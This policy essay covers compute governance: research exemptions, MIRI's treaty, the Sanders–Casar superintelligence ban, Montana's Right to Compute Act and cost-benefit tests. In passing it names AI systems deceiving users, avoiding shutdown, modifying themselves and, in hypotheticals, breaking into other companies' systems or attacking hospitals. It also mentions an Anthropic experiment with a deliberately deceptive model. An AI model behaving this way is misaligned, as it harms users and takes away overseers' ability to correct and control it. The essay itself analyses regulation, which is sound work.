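Small experiments may become less important. Among innovations that used more than negligible compute, the number of operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware about 2.1-fold. Computing power per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips don't explain all of the increase. If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will use about 10^24 operations and roughly 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. But the trend doesn't prove that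 researchers needed more compute, since they may have used it simply because they had it.

Supporters of a research exemption can also use this study. If strict caps on researchers would still let half of the innovations through, the caps would do a lot of harm to science for a limited gain in safety. Barnett, who thinks it is probably worth giving up some speed in AI for greater safety, instead argues that governments would need to combine caps with other measures, such as legal restrictions.

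### MIRI's treaty

Barnett and three colleagues at MIRI proposed such restrictions in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). Under their proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly all mental work, until developers could proceed safely.

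The treaty would ban training a model with more than 10^24 operations. Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers could train models under monitoring, and below 10^22 they would need no approval. A separate limit of 10^23 would apply to further training of an existing model. Owners would also have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about half a million dollars in 2025, and let inspectors monitor it.

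These limits would affect ordinary academic work. The university department with 64 H100s would have to register them, and its month-long training run of 6.6 × 10^22 operations would need monitoring. The limits would let the department repeat the training of Pythia-1B freely but would stop anyone from repeating DeepSeek-V3's. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years at 40% utilisation to reach 10^24 operations, so the registration limit leaves a good margin against secret training with current methods.

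The treaty also restricts research because better methods would reduce that margin. Governments would ban work that advances AI towards superintelligence, including work on more efficient training. They would also ban work that would make the treaty harder to verify, such as better ways to train a model across scattered machines. These bans would apply no matter how little computing power a researcher used.

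Under the treaty, people could keep using today's AI systems, train small models and own a few advanced chips. Researchers could also study the safety of existing models, as long as they avoided the restricted subjects. Scher and colleagues think the treaty could prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it now, but acknowledge that governments lack the political will and that new methods could make it less effective.

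The restrictions on research follow from the rest of the treaty. If a model slightly above today's frontier could kill everyone, a paper that lets people train it on a few unregistered chips would be extremely dangerous. The argument is much weaker for someone who expects serious but recoverable harm, because the same paper might let a hospital train a useful model it couldn't otherwise afford.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

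Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would make some of these ideas American law. Its definition of superintelligence, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, covers AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their earlier summary, also included AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, so the later definition would cover fewer systems.

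The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that nobody could develop, deploy, acquire or distribute such a system. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include a system's ability to deceive humans, modify its own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. HK01's Chinese-language report *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* adds avoiding shutdown, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. It says the ban would extend to owning or funding a prohibited system.

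A temporary pause would cover a wider group of models. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the general threshold in the House bill as 10^25 operations, which the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered model, or deploy an unreleased one. After the pause, developers would have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a model publicly.

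The pause would not apply to models below 10^25 operations, and the ban on precursor characteristics would not affect most of them. Nearly all the academic training surveyed by Khandelwal and colleagues would be exempt from the pause. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

Academics who work with other people's models would have less freedom. The largest Llama 3.1 model is above the threshold, so a university group could not fine-tune it during the pause, even if the work took one chip an afternoon. The same group could fine-tune DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2.5, which are probably below the threshold. American researchers might therefore have to switch from an American model to Chinese ones. They could presumably still study the Llama model without changing it.

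The precursor list could affect safety research at any scale. Anthropic's experiment with hidden security flaws required a model that deceived its users. If the ban has no compute threshold and no research exception, it would outlaw even a small version of that experiment. The sponsors' summary contains no exception for universities or safety researchers, but it does have the new agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. An exception for controlled experiments would fit naturally under that supervision.

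Clear wording is important because of the penalties. According to Tom's Guide, company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly break the law could face up to 20 years in prison. HK01 reports that employees who don't make decisions would be banned from the industry for ten years. An independent researcher could therefore risk prison for an experiment that would only get a junior employee at a large company banned.

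Some safety researchers support the bill anyway. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, saying superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games." Researchers who think the danger is that great may accept losing some of their own experiments.

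The bill's chances improved when Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but President Trump has promised to encourage superintelligence. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says that divided government makes the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain. It also reports that Representative Ro Khanna plans a separate bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal guardrails are in place.

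Recursive self-improvement creates a new problem for research exemptions. Legislators wrote the existing ones with human scientists in mind, but a company could soon have thousands of AI agents designing and testing its next model. Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act would exempt all of this work as development before release, whether people or AI agents did it.

### What a ban on research would require

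Critics of these bans object first to the monitoring. Looking for large clusters won't reveal an eight-chip experiment. To enforce a ban on more efficient training methods, officials would have to know what researchers are working on. They might interview researchers, place auditors in laboratories and encourage colleagues to report violations. This is more intrusive than checking a cloud customer's bill, and it would affect many people who have never used more than one server.

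A ban would probably slow progress noticeably even if some people ignored it. Most scientists obey the law, and they need to publish, recruit students and apply for grants, which is hard to do with an illegal project. Developers also already keep many of their best methods secret, so the published research is less complete than it was ten years ago. However, anyone who ignored the ban would work in secret, and regulators would learn less about how much computing a dangerous model requires.

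Safety researchers also need some of the methods that a ban would restrict. A cheaper training method lets a university group test a safety technique on ten models instead of one. Someone studying how to detect deception has to understand how training produces it. A government could license a few secure laboratories to do restricted work, but this would leave out most of today's academic safety researchers. The licensed laboratories would probably include the companies that critics already consider too powerful.

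If the US banned algorithmic research, researchers abroad might continue it. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, although he warns that developers tend to cite their own colleagues. He also thinks rival countries already have enough hardware for today's algorithmic research, so US chip controls are unlikely to slow it much. A ban would then give up American discoveries, and the early warning they provide of what is possible, while doing little to keep the compute requirement from falling.

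Advocates of a ban agree that it needs other countries to take part. MIRI's treaty depends on the United States and China joining together. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says the bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere. But the domestic pause would not wait for an agreement, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose it for that reason. Their objection is stronger against a ban on methods than against a pause in large training runs, because a country can watch for large clusters abroad but would find it very hard to know whether a foreign laboratory was quietly improving an algorithm.

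### How biologists exempt experiments

Biologists have worked since 1976 under rules that sort research by hazard. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) first issued these guidelines for research with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different sources. The guidelines now also cover synthetic genetic material.

The level of review depends on the experiment. A famous university must get the same approval for a dangerous experiment as a small college does. Scientists who want to give a microbe resistance to a drug may need approval from the NIH director if this could make a disease harder to control. Many experiments with human pathogens need approval from a local biosafety committee before they start. For some lower-risk work, the scientist can notify the committee and begin at once. Other experiments are exempt, including much routine work with a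 harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*.

Whether the guidelines apply does depend partly on the institution, though. If it receives NIH support for this kind of research, they cover all such research there, whoever pays for it. A private company with no NIH funding can often ignore them. A law on AI would need to avoid this gap, since companies do most of the largest training runs without public research money.

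An AI version could exempt most small experiments, require notice before anyone trains a deliberately deceptive model in a sealed test environment, and require approval before anyone trains a biological model on data about dangerous human viruses. A local committee could handle most cases faster than a national agency. It could also keep the details of unpublished work within the university, whereas a national register would give them to the government.

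Biologists usually know which organism they are working with and have lists that rank pathogens by danger, but AI researchers may not know what a model can do until they have trained it. A committee reviewing AI research would therefore sometimes have to approve an experiment without knowing its hazard. This uncertainty is tolerable for small models, because they mostly resemble models that people have already tested, but it is much more serious for frontier models.

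General methods are also hard to classify by hazard. FlashAttention can help train both a hospital's diagnostic model and a frontier laboratory's dangerous one. Biology also has general tools, and the NIH guidelines mostly regulate how scientists use them. A researcher who improves a gene-editing technique in harmless bacteria does not need special approval just because someone else might later use it on a pathogen. By this reasoning, most research on efficient training should be exempt.

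MIRI could reply that a new gene-editing technique leaves other barriers in place, since an attacker must still obtain a pathogen and work with it safely, whereas a more efficient training method weakens the main barrier that a compute limit relies on. The difference is real, but its importance depends on how few chips a catastrophic model would need. Regulators could still find the cluster if better methods lowered the requirement from 100,000 chips to 50,000, but if the requirement fell to eight, there would be no large cluster to find.

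### Actor, purpose or hazard?

An exemption for universities is easy to administer, since a regulator can check a list of accredited institutions. But it leaves out independent researchers and small non-profits, who may do the same work with fewer resources. It also encourages arrangements between universities and companies, because many AI professors work for both. New York limits its exemption to academic research, which helps, but someone must then decide whether a jointly funded project is academic.

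An exemption by purpose better fits the reason for protecting research. Yet nearly every training run is research until the developer releases the model, and a company can truthfully say it wants to learn what a larger model will do. The intention to publish is easier to check than the motive. But an exemption based on that intention favours distributing results as widely as possible, which is good for most science but not for the few discoveries that make a catastrophic ability cheap to acquire.

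Hazard is the best basis for regulating the few experiments that could be dangerous at any size. Researchers should not have to prove that an ordinary experiment is harmless, because that could take longer than running it. A compute threshold can exempt most ordinary experiments without requiring researchers to show that they are academics. Below the threshold, rules could still cover a short list of specific hazards, with a safe harbour for researchers who register their experiments and keep the results secure.

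A university should have to report a training run above the threshold, just as a company does. The model could be equally dangerous, and the university may have weaker security. The regulator could still waive fees, help with the paperwork, or accept review by an existing ethics or biosafety committee that has the right expertise.

Research on efficient training should stay exempt for now. A ban in one country would intrude on many researchers and probably slow the field only slightly. The case for restricting this research would be much stronger if tests showed that a few dozen chips were nearly enough to train a model that could cause a catastrophe, and if the countries with the most AI researchers agreed to the same limits.

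## Should the law recognise a right to compute?

An exemption for researchers or small training runs exists only if legislators write one. A right to compute would protect computing by default and require the government to justify each restriction, which would write permissionless innovation into law. In April 2025 Montana became the first US state to pass such a law, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). The law covers far more than AI, and Montanans have mostly argued about it in disputes over where companies may build data centres.

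### Who has to prove what

American courts usually defer to governments on economic regulation. Someone who challenges an ordinary business rule must show that it has no rational connection to any legitimate purpose, and the government doesn't have to produce evidence. But under strict scrutiny, the government must prove that its rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which usually means that no less restrictive rule would work. Courts apply this test mainly to laws that restrict speech because of its content or treat people differently by race, and governments often lose.

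Suppose a county bans new data centres because of noise. Under ordinary review, the county would probably win by pointing out that data centres can be noisy. Under strict scrutiny, it would have to show that the noise seriously harms people there and that a decibel limit wouldn't protect them.

Supporters of a right to compute want this change. ALEC Action's letter *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute*, about one of the bills that followed Montana's, says the right "flips that burden onto the government". *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026), testimony from the technology trade association NetChoice, describes the bill's test as strict scrutiny.

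### Montana's act, clause by clause

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires any restriction on privately owning or using "computational resources" for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Restrictions include laws, local ordinances, permits, conditions and tests, so both a ban and a compulsory safety test could count.

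Read literally, the definition of computational resources covers any tool, digital or analog, that helps people compute, store, transmit or use information, including a pencil. It sets no compute threshold, so it applies to a gaming computer, a cluster of 20,000 chips and a downloaded open-weight model.

The phrase "lawful purposes" keeps fraudsters from invoking the right, but it may be circular. If a city could make a purpose unlawful by banning it, the Act would protect nothing. A court would probably ask whether the activity would be lawful without the restriction being challenged.

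The Act defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that no less restrictive means can achieve. It gives four examples:

- ensuring that AI-controlled critical infrastructure has a risk-management policy
- dealing with fraud and deception
- protecting people from anyone who knowingly distributes deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content
- preventing or stopping common-law nuisances from data centres, such as constant noise that makes a neighbour's house hard to live in

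The list is open-ended, so it could include stopping a pandemic or a large cyberattack, though it mentions neither. Any sensible judge would treat preventing mass death as at least as important as preventing fan noise. But a state worried about AI catastrophes would find it hard to show that its rule is "demonstrably" necessary to prevent something that has never happened.

The central clause describes the restrictions as ones that infringe "citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression", and that phrase could matter more than any of these definitions. If it describes every restriction on computing, then every restriction faces the strict test. If it is a condition, an owner must first prove that a constitutional right is at stake, and the Act adds much less to the protection the owner already had. The legislature's findings favour the broader reading, because they apply the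 test to "any restrictions" on private computing.

The Act also requires anyone who deploys a critical AI system that controls critical infrastructure to write a reasonable risk-management policy. The policy must take account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Deployers can write it after the system is running, and a plan prepared under federal rules can take its place. A system is critical if it makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a term the Act does not define.

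As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) would have required much more than the law that passed. Operators would have needed a way to disable the AI system's control and return the infrastructure to human control within a reasonable time, and would have had to review their risk policy every year and test it. The legislature dropped these duties before passing the bill, but some summaries still attribute them to the law. The Mackinac Center (2026), a free-market think tank in Michigan, says that the law requires a shutdown mechanism and an annual review. *2025 Capitol Tracker* (Olness and Dietrich, 2025) still lists the bill under a title that mentions shutdowns, though it records the votes accurately. The Senate passed the bill 50–0, and the House passed it 61–38, with only three Democrats in favour.

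Two smaller amendments changed the right itself. The original bill allowed restrictions only for compelling interests in public health or safety, but the final Act allows them for any interest of the highest order in protecting the public. The legislature also deleted "fee" from the list of government actions the Act covers, so a city that charged data centres a special fee could argue that the Act doesn't apply.

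A separate clause exempts federal law, which a state can't override anyway. A company in Montana therefore can't use the Act to avoid chip export licensing, or the FRONTIER Act if Congress passes it.

The Act is also a weak limit on the legislature that passed it. Its definition of government includes the state itself, but a later statute normally prevails over an earlier one. Legislators could pass a law licensing chips and state in it that the Act doesn't apply. Counties, cities and state agencies don't have that option, so the Act mainly protects computing from them.

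### The model bill and the other states

Montana already had a narrower law of this kind. The Montana Legislature's *Right to mine digital assets* (2025) stops local governments from keeping cryptocurrency miners out of industrial zones or imposing requirements on them that data centres don't face.

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model legislation for state lawmakers, has since promoted the broader right across the country. Its *Right to Compute Act* repeats most of Montana's wording but omits the duty to write a risk-management policy. The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025), an article by Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, dates ALEC's adoption of the model to August 2025, four months after Montana's governor signed the law, so Montana does not appear to have copied ALEC. ALEC featured the model again in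 March 2026, in a toolkit described in Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026).

New Hampshire came closest to following Montana. Its bill based the right on privacy as well as property and expression (New Hampshire Liberty Alliance, *HB1124 (2026) Detail*, 2026). The House passed it in March 2026, but the Senate sent it to interim study in May (New Hampshire General Court, *relative to the right to compute*, 2026), and it did not become law (Citizens Count, *HB 1124 (2026)*, 2026). Most public submissions opposed the bill, with 96 against and 11 in favour (NH Cornerstone, *HB1124*, 2026).

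New Hampshire legislators also considered a constitutional amendment, which would have bound the legislature too. A House committee voted 17–0 against it, and the House killed it in January 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *relating to the right to compute*.

The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would apply to state agencies and local governments but expressly exempts the General Assembly. FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* shows that a House committee approved an amended version in June 2026. The official status page, the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392*, still showed no full House vote in August. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the two-year session ends on 31 December.

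South Carolina's bill is nearly a copy of Montana's act. The South Carolina General Assembly's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) went to a House committee in January 2026. The regular session was scheduled to end in May, and in June LegiPlex's *South Carolina House Bill H4657* (2026) listed no further progress. Of the four states, only Montana has enacted the right.

### Property, speech and a building full of chips

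The Montana Legislature's *Right to compute* (2025) is based partly on the state constitution's right to acquire, possess and protect property, and it was placed among laws on state actions that affect private property. A computer is property, but courts rarely apply strict scrutiny on the basis of ownership alone. Landowners have to follow zoning rules, and people who own explosives or X-ray machines have to follow safety rules, even if the state can't prove that nothing milder would work.

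Barkley argues that computers should be treated differently because they amplify human thought, as the abacus and the slide rule did. If he is right, restricting computers also restricts thinking. This is a good argument when applied to a student's laptop, but it is less persuasive for a warehouse of chips that a company rents to other companies.

The free-expression argument has more support in case law. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed a licence, because its export rules treated encryption software as a munition. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It held that the licensing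 requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint on speech, because it applied before publication and left the decision largely to officials' discretion.

*Bernstein* is a weak precedent because the full appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing. But in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the constitution protects source code as speech. A third appeals court agreed in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs because the order targeted what the program did, not the ideas it expressed.

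Someone who publishes a new training algorithm can rely on *Bernstein* almost directly. Published weights are a harder case, because people run them but hardly anyone can read them. Running a large data centre is even less like what Bernstein wanted to do, which was to show other people his code. A limit on chips or electricity applies whatever the computer is calculating, and courts usually judge such rules by a milder test than strict scrutiny, even when the rules incidentally affect speech.

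Supporters can reply that governments have restricted speech through its tools before. In 1983 the US Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. The state exempted the first $100,000 of these supplies each year, so only a few large newspapers paid. The tax's narrow reach made the Court more suspicious, because a state could use such a tax to punish particular papers.

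That is awkward for compute governance, whose advocates set thresholds high so that only a few companies have to comply. If judges treated AI developers like newspapers, an exemption for small developers could count against the rule. The state's best answer would be that its threshold reflects danger, since a model trained with 10^26 operations may well be more dangerous than one trained with 10^20, while a large newspaper's ink is no more dangerous than a small one's.

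### Testing the Act on two imagined rules

Suppose a Montana agency with a general power to protect public safety requires developers to register any training run above 10^26 FLOP. Developers must give their name, the location and the expected amount of compute, and can then start the run immediately.

The agency could first argue that the Act doesn't apply, because sending a notice doesn't restrict anyone's computing. A developer would answer that the Act's definition of government actions includes conditions, and that a duty backed by fines is a condition. If the court agreed with the developer, the agency would have to show that preventing AI catastrophes is a compelling interest, which it probably could, and that it needs the registry. The developer might object that California already makes the largest companies publish safety plans, which Montana's officials can read for free, but officials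 couldn't learn from those plans that a run was about to start in Montana. The court would probably uphold the registry, because it applies to very few companies, collects only three facts and delays nobody.

Now suppose the agency forbids anyone to own an AI chip without a licence. The Act clearly applies, because the rule directly restricts ownership. The agency could cite the same interest, but a court would almost certainly strike the rule down, because the agency would have great difficulty showing that it was narrowly tailored. One H100 would need thousands of years to perform 10^26 operations, and depending on the definition, the rule might cover the graphics card in a gaming computer. Even the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would require registration only for clusters more powerful than 16 H100s. The agency might argue that one chip is enough to run a dangerous model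 somebody else has trained, but a court would then ask why it hadn't regulated the dangerous models instead.

The result is hardest to predict for a rule in between, such as registration and inspection of every cluster above 16 H100s. To defend it, the agency would need evidence that such small clusters could soon produce a catastrophic model. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, so honest experts could testify for either side. With evidence this uncertain, the agency would win under ordinary review but probably lose under the Act. Anyone who thinks the worst AI risks can't be proven until it is too late therefore has good reason to oppose the Act, even if it would allow the registry.

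### The fight over data centres in Missoula

No court appears to have applied the Act by the start of December 2026, but a case that invokes it is pending before Judge Shane Vannatta in Missoula District Court. Missoula's city council changed its zoning code in October. KPAX's *Local Missoula AI company files lawsuit against the City of Missoula* reports that the change essentially prohibited data centres in the city, apart from certain small-scale uses. CubCloud AI, a local company, sued the city in November.

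CubCloud has 18 employees and an 850-square-foot data centre in an industrial area, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *A new fight begins over data centers in Montana* (2026). The company complies with the new zoning but wants to add a separate building for more computers, which it says would cause no noise, smells or other nuisance. The city replies that the Act doesn't let data-centre companies locate anywhere they like. That is surely true, but if the court applies the strict test, the city will also have to explain why it couldn't protect residents with, for example, a noise limit.

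Critics see the Act mainly as protection for much larger builders. In July Missoula County adopted a one-year ban on new and expanded data centres. Drew, in *Montana counties take different approaches to data center regulation*, traces the ban to a since-abandoned proposal for an AI data centre of up to 29 megawatts at an old mill. A site that size could power roughly 20,000 H100s, enough to train a model above the American thresholds in about half a year, yet the Act gives it the same protection as CubCloud's 850 square feet.

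The county then studied its options and concluded in a draft that the Act probably did not allow a permanent ban, according to Montana Public Radio's *Missoula County releases draft study on data center impacts* (2026). Elsewhere in the state, a data-centre campus is already under construction near Broadview, and the Yellowstone County commissioners have asked their legislators to clarify the Act and preserve local zoning powers, according to KTVQ's *Yellowstone County commissioners make move to gain more control over data centers*.

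Kendall Cotton, whose Frontier Institute is helping CubCloud, replies that broad rules written against big technology companies can hurt small ones most. CubCloud is a good example, although a city could fix this with a more generous exemption for small data centres. Supporters can also point out that the Act leaves room for specific rules. Kidston writes in *Missoula County accepts report in pursuit of data center regulations* that the county may still be able to regulate noise, backup power, water use and location.

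But specific rules take a lot of work to write. KPAX's *Missoula community members craft proposed data center zoning regulations* describes residents whose draft grew from about 10 pages to more than 70 as they closed loopholes. They called the Act their main obstacle and tried to satisfy it by regulating only buildings and documented effects on neighbours. The residents are volunteers, whereas a large developer can pay lawyers to look for faults in their draft.

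### Vague words and emergencies

Critics can fairly call the Act vague. A county that wants to limit data centres can't tell how much evidence makes a rule "demonstrably" necessary, or whether the Act covers the power line to the building. Supporters can answer that judges have applied strict scrutiny for decades and will settle these questions case by case. But judges have had little practice applying it to machinery, and until they settle the questions, a cautious county may drop a rule it could have defended.

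The Act could also delay officials in an emergency. If an AI system were attacking hospitals from a data centre in Montana, they would want to disconnect it within hours. The Act doesn't require them to get a court's approval first. Missoula County, for instance, declared an emergency and imposed its ban in July, then published its draft study in October. But an owner could ask a judge to suspend an emergency order, and officials might hesitate to issue one if they weren't sure they could defend it. The shutdown duty in the original bill would have helped in one kind of emergency by giving operators of critical infrastructure a tested way to take back control from an AI system without waiting for an order.

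Barkley thinks the law should punish harmful conduct and leave general capabilities alone, and he points out that the Act still permits regulation for a compelling reason. Punishing conduct works for fraud and deepfakes, where the state can find the offender and help the victims, but it works badly for the catastrophes for which Heim and colleagues would reserve compute restrictions.

A narrower right would avoid much of this trouble. A statute could require strict scrutiny for restrictions on personal computers, small clusters and published code, and leave larger installations under ordinary review. It could also allow emergency orders that expire after two weeks unless officials justify them in court. The owner of a gaming computer would be as well protected from chip licensing as under Montana's act, and a county could still use its usual process to decide where to put a 29-megawatt data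 centre.

Montana's legislators could amend the Act in their 2027 session. Kidston reports that by November, two months before the session, they had requested about 50 draft bills on data centres.

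## How can a policymaker decide a particular case?

Montana's act makes the government justify any restriction on computing, but it gives an official little help in deciding which restrictions are worth having. Someone who has to decide whether a control should cover a particular activity can go through seven questions:

1. How bad is the worst plausible harm, and could people recover from it?
2. Does the harm depend on large amounts of compute?
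3. Would the control make the harm less likely?
4. Can the regulator enforce the control without intruding too much?
5. Would a narrower or later measure work nearly as well?
6. Who would bear the cost?
7. Could the government reverse its decision if it turned out to be wrong?

A policymaker can start with the worst plausible harm. If courts, insurers and ordinary regulators can deal with it, the activity should be exempt, and the policymaker can stop there. If the harm would be catastrophic but someone could cause it with a laptop, a compute control is the wrong tool. A harm should count as plausible only if the policymaker can describe the steps from the activity to the harm and give some evidence for each, because people can imagine a disaster following from almost any computation.

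*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes a serious danger that needed almost no compute. In 2021 two researchers took MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that normally penalises toxic molecules, and made it reward toxicity instead. In a few hours, a 2015 MacBook produced a list of more than 40,000 toxins, some of them predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. A compute threshold low enough to cover that laptop would cover nearly every other laptop too. Anderljung and Hazell would rather have developers offer such models only through their own servers and filter the outputs. They think controls on making the chemicals probably matter more, such as requiring synthesis companies to screen their orders.

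### Comparing the harm avoided with the use lost

Nearly every attempt to prevent misuse also hinders legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and assess it by multiplying two ratios:

value ratio = total harm from misuse / total value of legitimate use

targetedness ratio = percentage fall in harm / percentage fall in the value of use

(One sentence in their paper inverts the targetedness ratio, but their equation and argument require the form used here.) The product is the harm a control prevents divided by the legitimate value it destroys. Ignoring the cost of running it, a control does more good than damage when the product is above 1.

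Suppose people get $100 million of value a year from a model, and its misuse does $20 million of harm, so the value ratio is 0.2. A control that prevents half the harm and 5% of the use has a targetedness ratio of 10. The product of the two ratios is 2, meaning the control prevents twice as much harm ($10 million) as the value it destroys ($5 million). If the same control prevented 20% of the use, the product would be 0.5, and the control would destroy $20 million of value to prevent $10 million of harm.

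Compute controls are often poorly targeted because a chip seller knows much less about a customer's intentions than a company that can see what the customer asks a model to do. That company, in turn, knows less than a detective investigating the customer for fraud.

Targeting is even harder when misuse is rare. Anderljung and Hazell cite an OpenAI classifier that identified 26% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. If 100 out of 10,000 texts were machine-written, it would catch 26 of them and wrongly flag 891 human-written ones. Software that classifies cloud customers' jobs has the same problem when dangerous customers are rare.

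Anderljung and Hazell therefore think restrictions on capabilities are warranted when measures at later stages are not enough, the potential harm is high, and there is a targeted way to intervene. Their example is nuclear weapons. Defending against a nuclear attack is difficult, and deterring one by threatening retaliation risks escalation, so governments try to keep the weapons from spreading.

The value of legitimate use should include benefits to people who never use the model. For instance, if a control denied academics access to frontier models, everyone else would learn less about those models' faults. Anderljung and Hazell count only intentional misuse as harm, but an official should also count accidents, such as an agent breaking into another company's systems during a test.

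### What the proportionality test adds

A control could pass this comparison and still treat some people unfairly. Courts in many countries use a proportionality test to decide whether a government has gone too far in limiting a right. The UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013) is a useful parallel for compute governance because it also concerned a restriction meant to prevent a catastrophe. The Treasury had cut off a large Iranian commercial bank from British financial markets because of the bank's alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme.

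UK Human Rights Blog (2013) quotes the majority's version of the test. A court considers whether the government's objective is important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right, whether the measure is rationally connected to that objective, and whether a less intrusive measure was available. It then decides whether the measure strikes a fair balance between the individual and the community, given how severe the consequences are. The last step most clearly separates this test from American strict scrutiny, because even the mildest measure that works can fail if it does too much damage to the people it affects.

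Lord Reed, who dissented, worded the requirement about less intrusive measures more carefully. In his version, a milder alternative counts against the government only if it would not unacceptably compromise the objective. UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) traces his approach to a 1986 Canadian case, *R v Oakes*. His version is better for AI because a developer can nearly always suggest something milder than a control, such as a voluntary promise, and the official needs to know whether the milder measure would work.

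The bank won, mainly because the Treasury had singled it out while leaving alone other Iranian banks that posed a comparable risk. Exemptions can create the same problem. If a regulator exempts universities from a rule but applies it to a small non-profit that runs the same experiments on the same number of chips, the regulator needs a reason related to the danger.

For controls that collect information about people, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2020), the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, recommends looking at how many people a measure affects, what kind of data it covers and for how long, and whether someone could draw precise conclusions about private lives from that data. If the measure is disproportionate, the drafters can narrow it, add independent oversight or give it an expiry date instead of dropping it.

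Legal clarity makes enforcement harder. Anderljung and Hazell point out that detection works best when people don't know how it works, as with speed cameras. But an exemption has to be public so that people can rely on it. A regulator can publish the threshold and keep secret how it looks for people who split a large job to stay below it.

### Decisions that nobody can take back

Whether a decision is reversible affects how much evidence an official should want before making it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, made this point about choices that permanently change the natural environment. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the model in its simplest form. An owner who preserves a piece of land this year can still develop it next year, after learning more about what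 it is worth, but one who develops it now cannot later choose to preserve it. Preserving the land therefore has extra value that a simple comparison of average benefits leaves out.

Publishing a model's weights is a similar choice. Suppose a government must either let a developer publish now or make it wait six months for tests, and suppose the following invented figures. There is a 90% chance that the model is harmless, in which case publishing it is worth $1 billion, and a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case publishing it does $8 billion of damage. Publishing now is worth

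0.9 × $1 billion − 0.1 × $8 billion = $100 million

on average, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would approve it. Waiting reduces the benefit of a harmless model to $900 million. But if the tests reveal which kind of model it is, the government can allow publication only when the model is harmless, and the plan is worth 0.9 × $900 million, or $810 million.

Fisher's formula separates out the part that comes from learning:

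value of learning = E[max(P, W)] − max(E[P], E[W])

P is the value of publishing after six months, W is the value of withholding the model (zero here), and E is the probability-weighted average. With the test results, the government can choose the larger of P and W for each kind of model, which averages $810 million. Without them, it has to make one choice for both kinds, and the better choice, publishing, averages $10 million. Learning is therefore worth the difference, $800 million. Its value can't be negative, because a government that gets useless information can still do what it would have done anyway.

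However, OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, stresses that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. If the tests in the example couldn't distinguish the two kinds of model, the delay would cost $90 million and achieve nothing. An official who asks for more time should be able to name the test or measurement that would resolve the uncertainty.

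Regulation can be irreversible too. Pindyck (1998) shows in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* that permanent damage is a reason to act early, while compliance costs that companies can't recover are a reason to wait for better information. Charles Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, writes that sunk costs and political inflexibility often have a larger effect in environmental policy than irreversible damage does. Compute controls may be similar. A chip licensing system would create an agency and an industry of consultants who depend on it, and a start-up that closed because of licensing would probably not reopen after the system ended.

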